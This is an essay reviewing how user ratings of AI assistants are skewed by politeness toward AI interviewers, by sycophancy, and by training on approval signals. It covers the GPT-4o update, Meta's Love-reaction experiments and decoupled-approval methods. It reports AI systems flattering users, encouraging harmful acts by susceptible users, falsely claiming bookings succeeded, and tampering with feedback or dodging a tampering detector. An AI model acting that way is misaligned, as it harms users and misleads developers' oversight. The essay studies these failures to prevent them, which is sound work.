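Experiments with other machines have also had conflicting results. In *Media Equation Revisited* (Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues, 2009), 63 people talked for ten minutes to Max, an animated character. They rated Max higher when Max asked the questions than when they filled in a paper form in the same room. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, 25 people tried out handheld computers or a smartphone, and listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. In *Is the Social Desirability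 Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) found no support for the effect with robots.

Some of this disagreement may come from how familiar each machine was. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new to them. In *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, adults aged 18 to 29 no longer showed the effect, but people aged 43 to 51 did. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the theory still applies to chatbots because they are newer than desktop computers and give stronger social cues.

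Politeness to AI also seems to fade with use. In *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) measured how politely 1,684 people wrote to a conversational AI during a series of text-based tasks. Politeness declined, apart from a brief recovery at the start of the second task, and it declined faster than in a comparison set of conversations between humans. It lasted longer when the AI's icon was a human face. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found instead that users became more likely to thank a chatbot up to the fourth turn, after which the rate levelled off.

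The form of the interview may also matter. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes a 25-person experiment in which users were politer to ChatGPT when speaking than when typing. But all these studies of language measure politeness, and someone who has stopped typing "please" may still hesitate to tell an assistant that it has harmed them.

### Talking about oneself and judging the interviewer

One clear advantage of machine interviewers is that people worry less about being judged. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested this in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), using a health interview with an animated interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person in another room did. In both groups, a person actually controlled it in some interviews and a program did in others.

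People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged, scoring 16.5 on a questionnaire against 18.6 for the others. They also did less to present themselves favourably, scoring 56.3 against 59.8. Who was really in control made no difference to either score. The researchers reduced the sample from 239 to 154 by excluding some people, including those who had not believed what they were told, and this may have made the two groups less comparable. But a related study led by Lucas also found that people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing, according to USC, where she worked.

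Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, used a hidden camera to observe forty students answering recorded questions in a mock job interview. All the students heard the same distorted voice, but half believed it was a person and half believed it was a computer. Those who believed it was a person smiled more and filled silences on 47 per cent of the questions, compared with 28 per cent for the others.

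The students rated the interviewer similarly whether or not they thought it was human, although a study this small could have missed a difference. Students who got the job found the interviewer more likeable and more expert than those who didn't, so an assistant that compliments people during an interview might also improve its own ratings.

People can be franker about themselves with a machine than with a person and still be too kind when the machine asks them to judge it. A man who drinks alone may admit it to Claude more readily than to a nurse because he doesn't expect Claude to look down on him. If Claude then asks whether its advice about drinking helped, he may find it awkward to say no, just as he might if a nurse asked about her own advice.

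Being frank about themselves might also make people rate the interviewer more favourably. In Gratch and colleagues' experiment, people who believed the interviewer was automated also rated the system as more usable (72.5 versus 68.5), though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may have liked the system more because they were relieved not to be judged, or because the automation impressed them. In another experiment, summarised in *Understanding Users’ Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a survey chatbot with more human qualities led people to reveal more about themselves, but also to give more socially desirable answers.

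A user who answers yes to a question such as "Have you come to depend on me too much?" both admits a weakness and criticises the assistant. People might admit dependence more or less readily to an assistant than to a human interviewer, depending on whether the greater ease of admitting a weakness to an assistant outweighs the reluctance to criticise it directly.

Respondents may not notice that the interviewer has influenced them. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people knew their interviewer was artificial and rated it polite, clear and impartial. But people can give an interviewer kinder answers than they would give on a form, even if they all consider it impartial.

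People may also soften a judgement to avoid harming whoever they are judging. In *Reputation Inflation*, the economists Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied an online labour market where employers rated freelancers both publicly and privately. Public ratings rose over the years, but private ones did not rise in the same way until the platform began publishing summaries of them. Users attached to an assistant may worry that a bad rating will lead the company to change it, even though the assistant has no income to lose.

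### Anthropic's 81,000 interviews

For *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for AI during one week in December 2025. Anthropic believes this is the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever. Claude-based classifiers sorted the answers. Anthropic reports that 67 per cent of people view AI positively, and that 81 per cent said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted from it.

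The questions were about AI in general, and many people probably had other companies' products in mind when they answered, so neither figure is a rating of Claude. Still, if a developer used the same method to measure endorsement of its own assistant, each feature of the study could affect the result.

**Who took part.** Anthropic writes that it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account. According to the instructions in *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025), the invitation was a pop-up for people on the Free, Pro and Max plans who had signed up at least two weeks earlier. Daily users would have had many chances to see it, while someone who opens Claude on one day a month had only about a one-in-four chance of opening it during the week of the invitation. This difference in exposure probably made the results more positive, in addition to any survivorship bias.

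Anthropic concedes that the respondents were active users who had "found enough value to keep using AI". In a later article about the same interviews, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Anthropic adds that they all had personal accounts and had chosen to respond. It warns that such people may be more likely than others to report productivity gains.

Because Claude was the interviewer, people could have sounded more positive about AI out of politeness. They could also have sounded more negative, if they found it easier to tell Claude than a person that they had, say, become lazy. The main article's caveats don't mention the interviewer, but Anthropic had already acknowledged the problem in its report on a trial of the tool with 1,250 professionals. They knew that an AI was interviewing them about their use of AI, and Anthropic said this could have changed their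 answers or their willingness to engage.

In that trial, 97.6 per cent of participants rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7, but this doesn't show that they were frank. Their accounts also differed from Anthropic's usage data. About 65 per cent said that AI mainly worked with them on tasks, and 35 per cent that it mainly did tasks for them. In Claude conversations, the figures were 47 and 49 per cent. People may prefer to describe themselves as collaborators, but Anthropic notes that the two samples may differ and that users may edit Claude's work after a conversation ends. The same gap might also have appeared if participants had filled in a form instead of talking to an AI interviewer.

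Politeness didn't stop everyone from criticising Claude directly. A South Korean user who had confided in Claude during a strained friendship, and then lost the friend, told it, "I should have talked with that friend, not you." An American said that Claude had reinforced their inaccurate view of family problems. These examples can't show how many other people held back.

Claude's follow-up questions may also have shaped the answers. Many people began by talking about productivity and mentioned things like time with their family only after Claude asked what they hoped more productivity would make possible. The follow-up may have uncovered their real motives, or it may have prompted them to think of nobler ones. In the trial, Anthropic's instructions for planning the interviews included its hypotheses about each group of professionals. An interviewer that has the researchers' hypotheses can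 ask leading questions even if no one intends it to.

**The order and wording of the questions.** Claude first asked people what they would want AI to do for them if they had a magic wand. It then asked whether AI had "ever taken a step towards that vision", and only later whether AI could develop in ways contrary to their vision or values. By then people had spent some time talking about their hopes, and some may have been tired. Anthropic acknowledges that this order may have led people to focus on the positive and put less effort into describing their concerns.

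Anthropic left out people who did not answer the question about concerns. This removes some careless interviews, but it could also remove people who disliked the conversation and gave up, which would make the results more positive.

Anthropic replies that question order can't explain all of its results. People who mentioned a benefit of AI were more likely than others to mention the corresponding harm. For example, those who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic argues that if question order had created these links, they should all be about equally strong, but they ranged from 1.6 to 3 times. It adds that enthusiasts often described AI's drawbacks, though one might have expected them to defend their use of it.

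This is some evidence that people really have mixed feelings, although question order could affect some subjects more than others. It does not support the figures of 67 and 81 per cent, because the links between particular hopes and fears could stay the same even if the interview made everyone somewhat more positive.

The 81 per cent also comes from a question that is easy to say yes to. A person can truthfully say yes if AI has helped her once, even if it has since done her more harm than good, because the question doesn't cover steps backwards.

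The wording may also help explain Anthropic's finding that people had mostly experienced the benefits they mentioned but only anticipated many of the harms. The question about benefits asked what AI had already done, while the question about harms asked how it could develop. Of those who mentioned benefits for learning, 91 per cent had experienced or seen them, but only 46 per cent of those who worried that AI would weaken people's thinking had seen it happen. However, 79 per cent of people who complained about unreliability had encountered it themselves, so the wording can't explain the whole pattern.

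The 67 per cent is based on Claude's ratings of the transcripts, not people's ratings of their own opinions. Claude scored each transcript's attitude to AI from 1 to 7, and Anthropic counted a score of 5 or more as positive. Suppose a human reader would give 15 of every 100 transcripts a 4 because they are balanced, and Claude gives a third of those a 5. The share of positive transcripts would then be 5 percentage points too high.

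Claude could also make the opposite mistake by making opinion look worse than it is. Anthropic did this in a chart of "negative sentiment", which shows an average of 33 per cent because it counts everyone not classed as positive, including people with a neutral score of 4.

The later article on economics uses a more lopsided scale. Claude scored each person's productivity as 1 for "less productive", 2 for "no change", and 3 to 7 for increasing gains. If AI greatly helped half of the respondents and greatly hindered the other half, the average would be 4, which looks like a gain. The published average was 5.1, and 42 per cent of respondents gave no clear indication either way. Anthropic concedes Claude's inferences could be wrong and says the findings should be confirmed by surveys that ask about these subjects directly.

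### An experiment to isolate the effect

A developer could measure the interviewer effect by randomly assigning users to different interviewers and asking them all the same questions. The assistant would interview one group, another company's model a second and a human a third, while a fourth group filled in a form. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Who asks | Users who say the assistant has been good for them |
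|---|---|
| The assistant | 76% |
| Another company's model | 71% |
| A form | 70% |
| A human, by text chat | 66% |

The 5-point gap between the first two groups would suggest that people are kinder to the assistant when it asks about itself. The gap between the other model and the form is only 1 point, so being surveyed by an AI would otherwise make little difference.

The human interviewer's 66 per cent may be too low, because some users might hide their approval of an assistant from a human. In Anthropic's trial, 69 per cent of the general sample of professionals mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work, and one fact-checker kept quiet about using AI in front of a colleague who hated it. The form is probably the best comparison, since nobody is there to please or impress.

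For the comparison to work, the groups must differ only in who asks the questions. The questions should have fixed wording, with no follow-ups until people have answered all of them, because two models would choose different follow-ups. Everyone should get the same promise about who will read the answers. If people answer in their own words, the coders should not know which interviewer each person had.

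The developer should assign users to groups before inviting them, and report how many in each group took part. If people who dislike the assistant refuse to be interviewed by it but are willing to fill in a form, the interviews will produce a higher score than the forms even if nobody is being polite. Each user should also take the survey in only one format. In *Validity of Chatbot Use for Mental Health Assessment*, the same people answered a chatbot and two other kinds of questionnaire with breaks of about a minute between them, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have remembered their earlier answers.

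The survey could include a personal question whose answer the developer can check, such as how often the user asked the assistant for emotional support last week. With users' permission, the developer could compare their answers with its logs. If users admitted more of this use to the assistant than to a human interviewer, but also rated the assistant higher when it asked the questions, the developer would have evidence of both effects in the same users.

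With 2,000 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the difference between any two would be about 3 percentage points. If Anthropic had divided its 80,508 respondents equally among the groups, the margin would have been about 1 point. The human interviews would be the main expense. If they took 10 to 15 minutes each, as Anthropic's did, 2,000 interviews would take 330 to 500 hours.

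A developer could then keep using its assistant as the interviewer and subtract the measured effect from the score, but it would have to repeat the experiment from time to time. Suppose politeness adds 5 points this year and only 3 next year, because users have got used to the assistant. If true approval rises by 1 point, the uncorrected score will fall by 1. A new version with a human voice could instead increase the number of points that politeness adds.

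## How an assistant's behaviour changes the ratings it receives

Even if a developer avoids the politeness problem by surveying everyone on a form, a user can answer frankly and still report an opinion that the assistant gave him, like the man who came to see his brother the way the assistant described him.

An assistant's behaviour can raise its ratings in two ways. It can change a user's view during a conversation, before anyone asks for a rating. And if the developer trains on ratings, later versions will do more of whatever people rated highly. The first can happen even if the developer never trains on ratings. An assistant trained on them can also get a thumbs-up without changing the user's view, for example by hiding a mistake.

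### One conversation with an agreeable assistant

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

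The researchers then tested how this affects people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. (Their 2025 preprint of the same title covered two of the three, with 1,604 people.) In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the writer in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either defended or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

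The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeable reply compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined dispute, second experiment (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
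| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read agreement. Participants who had read agreement also trusted the source of the reply more, by 0.4 to 0.7 points.

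A developer that collected ratings and return rates would see only the last two rows and conclude that the agreeable assistant was better. The 0.46-point gain in the live chat is about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the same size as the shift that raised approval from 70 to 80 per cent in the earlier politeness example.

The experiments had no neutral group, so part of the gap may come from people marking down a reply that criticised them. Cheng and colleagues say that participants often took neutral replies as approval. The lack of a neutral group matters little to a developer choosing between two versions, since the more agreeable one gets higher ratings either way, but it matters more to the claim of harm. In the live chat, nobody else judged who had been right, and the critical version condemned everyone. If some participants had behaved well, some of those people may have been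 too willing to apologise afterwards.

Participants rated the replies immediately after reading them, so the experiments also can't separate two possible reasons for the higher ratings. People may enjoy agreement, in which case the effect could fade before a later survey. Or the reply may have convinced them that they were right, and they could keep approving of the assistant for as long as they believed that.

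An assistant can influence people even when they rate it poorly. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People thought less of the replies labelled as AI-written and trusted them less, but agreeable replies affected their judgement of the dispute about as much under either label. Asking users whether the assistant is biased would not help much to detect this influence. In the preprint, people who had talked to the agreeable version called it objective or fair about as often as those who had talked to the critical one.

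Some users notice when an assistant flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who stopped chatting with an assistant because they felt it was manipulating them, and then used it only for practical tasks. If many users react this way, ratings of personal conversations will come increasingly from people who like the flattery.

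### What training on approval selects

Suppose a developer scores each reply during training with the formula

reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval.

Quality is a grader's judgement of the reply, and approval is the share of users expected to like it. The weight on approval is *w*. Suppose a user asks whether his business plan is ready for investors. A blunt answer that explains the plan's main flaw scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval. An agreeable answer that mentions the flaw only in passing scores 0.7 for quality and 0.8 for approval.

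| Weight on approval (*w*) | Blunt answer | Agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Once *w* exceeds 0.5, training favours the agreeable answer. Approval then rises from 60 to 80 per cent while quality falls, and an A/B test based on thumbs ratings would show an improvement.

The tipping point is the quality lost divided by the sum of the quality lost and the approval gained, here 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. It varies by subject. If the user asks who was to blame for a quarrel, a blunt answer might please only 20 per cent of people and an agreeable one 80 per cent. With the same quality scores, the tipping point falls to 0.25. A developer that set *w* at 0.3 would get blunt answers about business plans and agreeable ones about quarrels, and might not discover the agreeable ones if it tested only business plans.

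A careless grader has a similar effect. If the grader misses most of what the agreeable answer left out and scores its quality at 0.85, the tipping point for the business plan drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

Keeping *w* below the tipping point doesn't remove the problem, because training can select from far more than two answers. With *w* at 0.1, an answer that scores 0.89 for quality and 0.8 for approval gets a combined score of 0.881, which beats the blunt answer's 0.870. Even a small weight will produce some flattery wherever flattery barely lowers quality.

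Real systems seem to show the same tendency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier research in which some kinds of sycophancy increased after training on human preferences, possibly because the people giving feedback preferred agreeable replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The combined model did well in most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which don't involve live users, and the small group who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it.

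Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that could have settled the question, so it relied on favourable numbers over a few testers' impressions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

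In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. In a longer explanation on 2 May, it gave an "early assessment" that the changes may have combined to cause the sycophancy. It said they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI added that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

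In this formula, adding a new signal can weaken an existing one, even if the existing signal itself stays the same. When a developer adds approval with a weight of *w*, the weight on quality falls from 1 to 1 − *w*.

OpenAI's two statements do not give the weights or compare versions trained with and without the thumbs data. The case is good evidence that a sycophantic model can pass an A/B test, but weaker evidence that ratings made the model sycophantic, since several things changed at once.

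OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when A/B results look good, to add sycophancy tests and to give testers' impressions more weight. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first. In its August 2025 post rejecting time spent as a measure of success, the company said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

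Volunteers can help find faults, but their approval would be a poor guide to whether other users approve. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, although it gives the assistant more time to influence users, as happens to Alice in Carroll and colleagues' example.

### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart, called a Love reaction, on a reply, and about one reply in 1,000 gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the prediction had alongside scores for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). Each version answered at least a million prompts in an A/B test.

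| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. This led the version that gave hearts the most weight to end conversations for no reason and say goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

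The chatbot's replies also became more cheerful. The number of hearts grew most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users have few ways to check an answer. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for refusing requests it should have refused.

Across ten earlier chatbots, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users gave, but nobody had trained those chatbots to raise the score. After the researchers used the reward model for training, hearts increased as predicted, but the link between hearts and helpfulness weakened.

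A reward model can also be wrong about what users will like. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's chatbots for social conversation. The reward model rated the twelfth version higher in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on conversations with users, an unusually high figure. But when Meta released it, a measure of how deeply people engaged fell by 2.9 per cent. The researchers now treat any figure above 65 per cent as a warning.

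An A/B test catches this kind of error because users respond badly to the new version. It won't catch needless goodbyes if the developer counts only hearts, because the goodbyes increase the number of hearts. Han and colleagues could see the harm because they also measured helpfulness, using a model they had trained on paid annotators' judgements.

### When only some users reward the behaviour

Training can also produce bad behaviour that only a few users encourage. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful. Some gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them, while the rest preferred responsible advice.

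Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage them while advising everyone else properly. It could identify them from hints in their background descriptions, for instance that they depended on the chatbot.

This would be hard to see in a developer's figures. If 2 per cent of users were susceptible and encouragement raised their approval from 40 to 90 per cent, overall approval would rise by only 1 percentage point. Someone who read conversations with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13 per cent chance of finding no susceptible user. In the experiment where 2 per cent of users were susceptible, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

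The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, had little effect on the therapy chatbot. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In a second setting, where a booking tool kept failing, this filter stopped the assistant from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

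All the users in the experiments were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward harmful behaviour. The experiments therefore show what training can do when such users exist, but not how common such users are.

Later work suggests that the outcome depends on what the model knows about each user. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from none to half, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used.

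Before training, the model sided with 34 per cent of the writers whom readers had found at fault. Training raised that figure by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of users who wanted validation, and hardly changed it when no users did. The model also sided more often with writers who were not at fault, so it had become more willing to take anyone's side, not less able to tell who was at fault. Asking it to be honest did not measurably reduce the effect. Among writers at fault, the rise was 11 points for those who asked for honesty and 13 for those who made no request.

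When the model could see during training what each user wanted, it behaved roughly as Williams and colleagues had found. It sided with at least 96 per cent of the users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. An assistant that remembers its users may be in a similar position. Zhang and colleagues also relied on simulated users, and mostly on a single model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real products.

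If the pattern carries over, non-response bias affects the assistant's behaviour as well as its score. Suppose people who want validation are 10 per cent of users but leave 30 per cent of the ratings. At the rate Zhang and colleagues measured, training on those ratings would make the assistant side with people at fault 6 to 9 points more often than training on a representative sample.

Replacing users' own ratings with a model's estimate of how well the conversation went might not help much. In one test, the rating model did not know what the user wanted and had no instruction to reward agreement. Even so, when half the users sought validation, the assistant sided more often with writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The share it sided with rose by 13 percentage points, compared with 17 under the original reward. The rating model could see how users had responded, and probably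 inferred their preference from that. A classifier that infers satisfaction from a user's next message could pick up the preference in the same way.

### What ratings reveal about failures

Developers can fairly reply that ratings also reflect real failures. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Meta, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of thumbs-down a person gave on their first day was associated with 7 per cent lower odds of being active in the second week. Han and colleagues point out that paid annotators follow the developer's guidelines and may not care about the same things as users.

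Records of real use can expose faults that a developer's own staff would miss. Meta's social chatbots often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. Nie and colleagues used examples from live conversations to correct the training data, and also corrected the reward model, which had favoured English. The failure rate dropped from 75 to 1.5 per cent.

In that case people looked at the failures and worked out their causes. Training directly on thumbs ratings skips this step, and it can remove the complaints without fixing the failures. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant to book a flight, the booking tool fails for 20 of them, and everyone who hears about a failure gives a thumbs-down.

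| | Flights booked | Thumbs-down that day |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant, which admits every failure | 80 | 20 |
| Assistant with a partly repaired tool | 90 | 10 |
| Assistant that always claims success | 80 | 0 |

An engineer who read the 20 complaints would learn that the tool was broken, but a training process that used only the thumbs ratings would rank the third assistant above the second. The developer could detect the false claims by surveying users after their travel dates, when they would know whether they had a ticket.

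## Training methods that remove the incentive to influence ratings

Travellers eventually find out whether they have a ticket, but someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may never find out as clearly whether the advice was good. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change the training so that an assistant gains nothing by influencing the people who rate it.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

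The system learns what to aim for from users' answers, which its own actions affect. Suppose two versions of an assistant give identical help and benefit users equally, but one adds compliments. The developer uses approval to estimate the value of the help. If 60 per cent of users approve of the plain version and 80 per cent approve of the flattering one, the same help gets a higher estimate when it comes with compliments, so training on that estimate will favour compliments.

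Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call this kind of learning riggable. Learning is unriggable if, for any two ways of behaving, A and B,

expected result of learning under A = expected result of learning under B.

The equality must hold from every point in the interaction onwards. It concerns averages, so a survey that gives 58 per cent one week and 63 the next may only be noisy. But the compliments move the average itself from 60 to 80 per cent, so the developer's learning process is riggable.

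A stricter condition is that learning be uninfluenceable, meaning that its result depends only on facts the system cannot affect. In symbols,

P(goal | history) = Σ P(goal | world) × P(world | history),

where the history is everything the system has done and observed, and the sum runs over the worlds it might be in. The system's actions can help it discover which world it is in, but they can't change which goal is right in that world. If the developer valued the help by asking only people who had received it without compliments, the answer would be 60 per cent whichever version it released.

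Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy and earns 10 points, while the doctor's earns 1. If the child knows only that the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the learning is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask. Even if asking the mother lost the child a point under both goals, the child would still ask her, because the remaining 9 points are more than the 1 point from asking the father. An assistant trained on riggable ratings could likewise put effort into compliments that help nobody.

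A system can also rig its learning by not asking what its goal should be. In one simulation, both parents would have answered "doctor", and the software agent learned to avoid them. Its goal therefore stayed half banker and half doctor, and it went directly to the banker's money. This scored 4.9 under the mixed goal but −0.1 under the correct one.

Unriggable learning can still go wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. With or without the swap, the point has an even chance of depending on a white victory, so the learning is unriggable. The program will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

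Armstrong and colleagues propose basing learning on what would have happened without the system. They imagine telling a system to maximise a reward described in an envelope. The system can't affect a description written an hour ago, but if someone will write it in an hour, the system can write its own. If the instruction instead refers to what people would have written had they never switched the system on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. For an assistant, the equivalent is what a user would say about a reply if the assistant had never influenced him. Nobody can observe that, so the developer would have to estimate it from other people's answers.

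The researchers also warn that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for assistants, because users need to be able to correct them. For example, a woman who tells her assistant to stop drafting her emails is changing its goal, but if the assistant can talk her out of the request, it can influence its own goal too.

### Decoupled approval

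Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, leave the feedback open to influence but try to make influencing it pointless. Their method separates the action that a system carries out from the action that a person judges:

1. The system draws an action to carry out, using its current probabilities of choosing each one.
2. It draws another action from the same probabilities, independently of the first draw.
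3. It carries out the action from step 1, which may influence the person giving feedback.
4. The person says how good the action from step 2 would be in that situation.
5. Training makes the judged action more likely if approval was high and less likely if it was low.

Suppose the assistant is equally likely to choose the plain or the flattering reply, and that a compliment adds 20 points to the user's rating of whatever they judge next.

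| Reply the user receives | Approval when judging the plain reply | Approval when judging the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 60% |
| Flattering | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

In ordinary training, people rate the reply they received, so the flattering reply scores 80 and the plain one 60. In decoupled training, both score 70. If the compliments made the reply slightly worse, so that an uninfluenced user would give it 55, it would still win under ordinary training, by 75 to 60, but the plain reply would win under decoupled training, by 70 to 65.

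Each recorded score is the true approval of the judged action plus a shift caused by the action carried out. Because the two actions are drawn independently, the average shift is the same for every judged action and cancels out when training compares them.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can change the feedback by pushing the blocks.

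| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training on feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on approval, before decoupling was added. Agents trained this way took the action with the highest immediate approval and left the supervisor to consider its long-term effects. They tampered when they came across the blocks but did not seek them out. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent.

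The researchers also tried using an automatic detector to penalise tampering. The agent learned to nudge the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered in 84 per cent of episodes. A developer that penalises flattery with a classifier runs a similar risk, since training will favour any flattery that the classifier misses.

In these experiments, a neural network trained on the true scores supplied the approval instead of a person, and each result averages only two training runs. A human supervisor would find decoupling harder, because she would have to imagine the results of an action that nobody took. A programmer, for example, could only guess whether a fix he hadn't tried would work.

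### When influence changes what people want

The cancellation works only if the shift is the same for every action the person might judge. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the person's approval of those actions in particular.

Flattery may be one of these, since people who receive compliments may come to expect them. Suppose a flattering reply raises approval of flattering replies by 20 points but leaves approval of plain ones at 60. An uninfluenced user would again give the flattering reply 55. If the assistant flatters people a share *p* of the time, decoupled training compares 60 with 55 + 20*p*. When *p* is 10 per cent, the flattering reply averages 57, so training makes it rarer. When *p* is 50 per cent, it averages 65, so training makes it more common. The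 two replies tie when *p* is 25 per cent. This fits the researchers' suggestion that their method might still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but a model that already flatters often would learn to flatter more.

Text creates a further difficulty because a user has to read a reply to judge it. The simulated agent could submit an action for judgement without carrying it out, but a compliment flatters the user when he reads it, even if the assistant shows it to him only for a rating.

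Influence also lasts beyond a single reply. After weeks of hearing that his brother is in the wrong, the man in the earlier example will prefer replies that blame his brother, whether he receives them or only rates them. Drawing the reply he receives separately from the one he rates can't undo this, because earlier conversations have shaped his view of both. If those weeks had only made him rate every reply 10 points higher, that would not affect decoupled training.

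Another approach prevents training from rewarding this kind of slow influence. *MONA* (2025) proposes scoring each action by its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects, without crediting it for later rewards. Suppose an assistant discouraged a user from confiding in friends, and the user then rated it more highly for months. Training would not credit those ratings to the earlier advice, and would reinforce the advice only if the overseer approved of it at the time.

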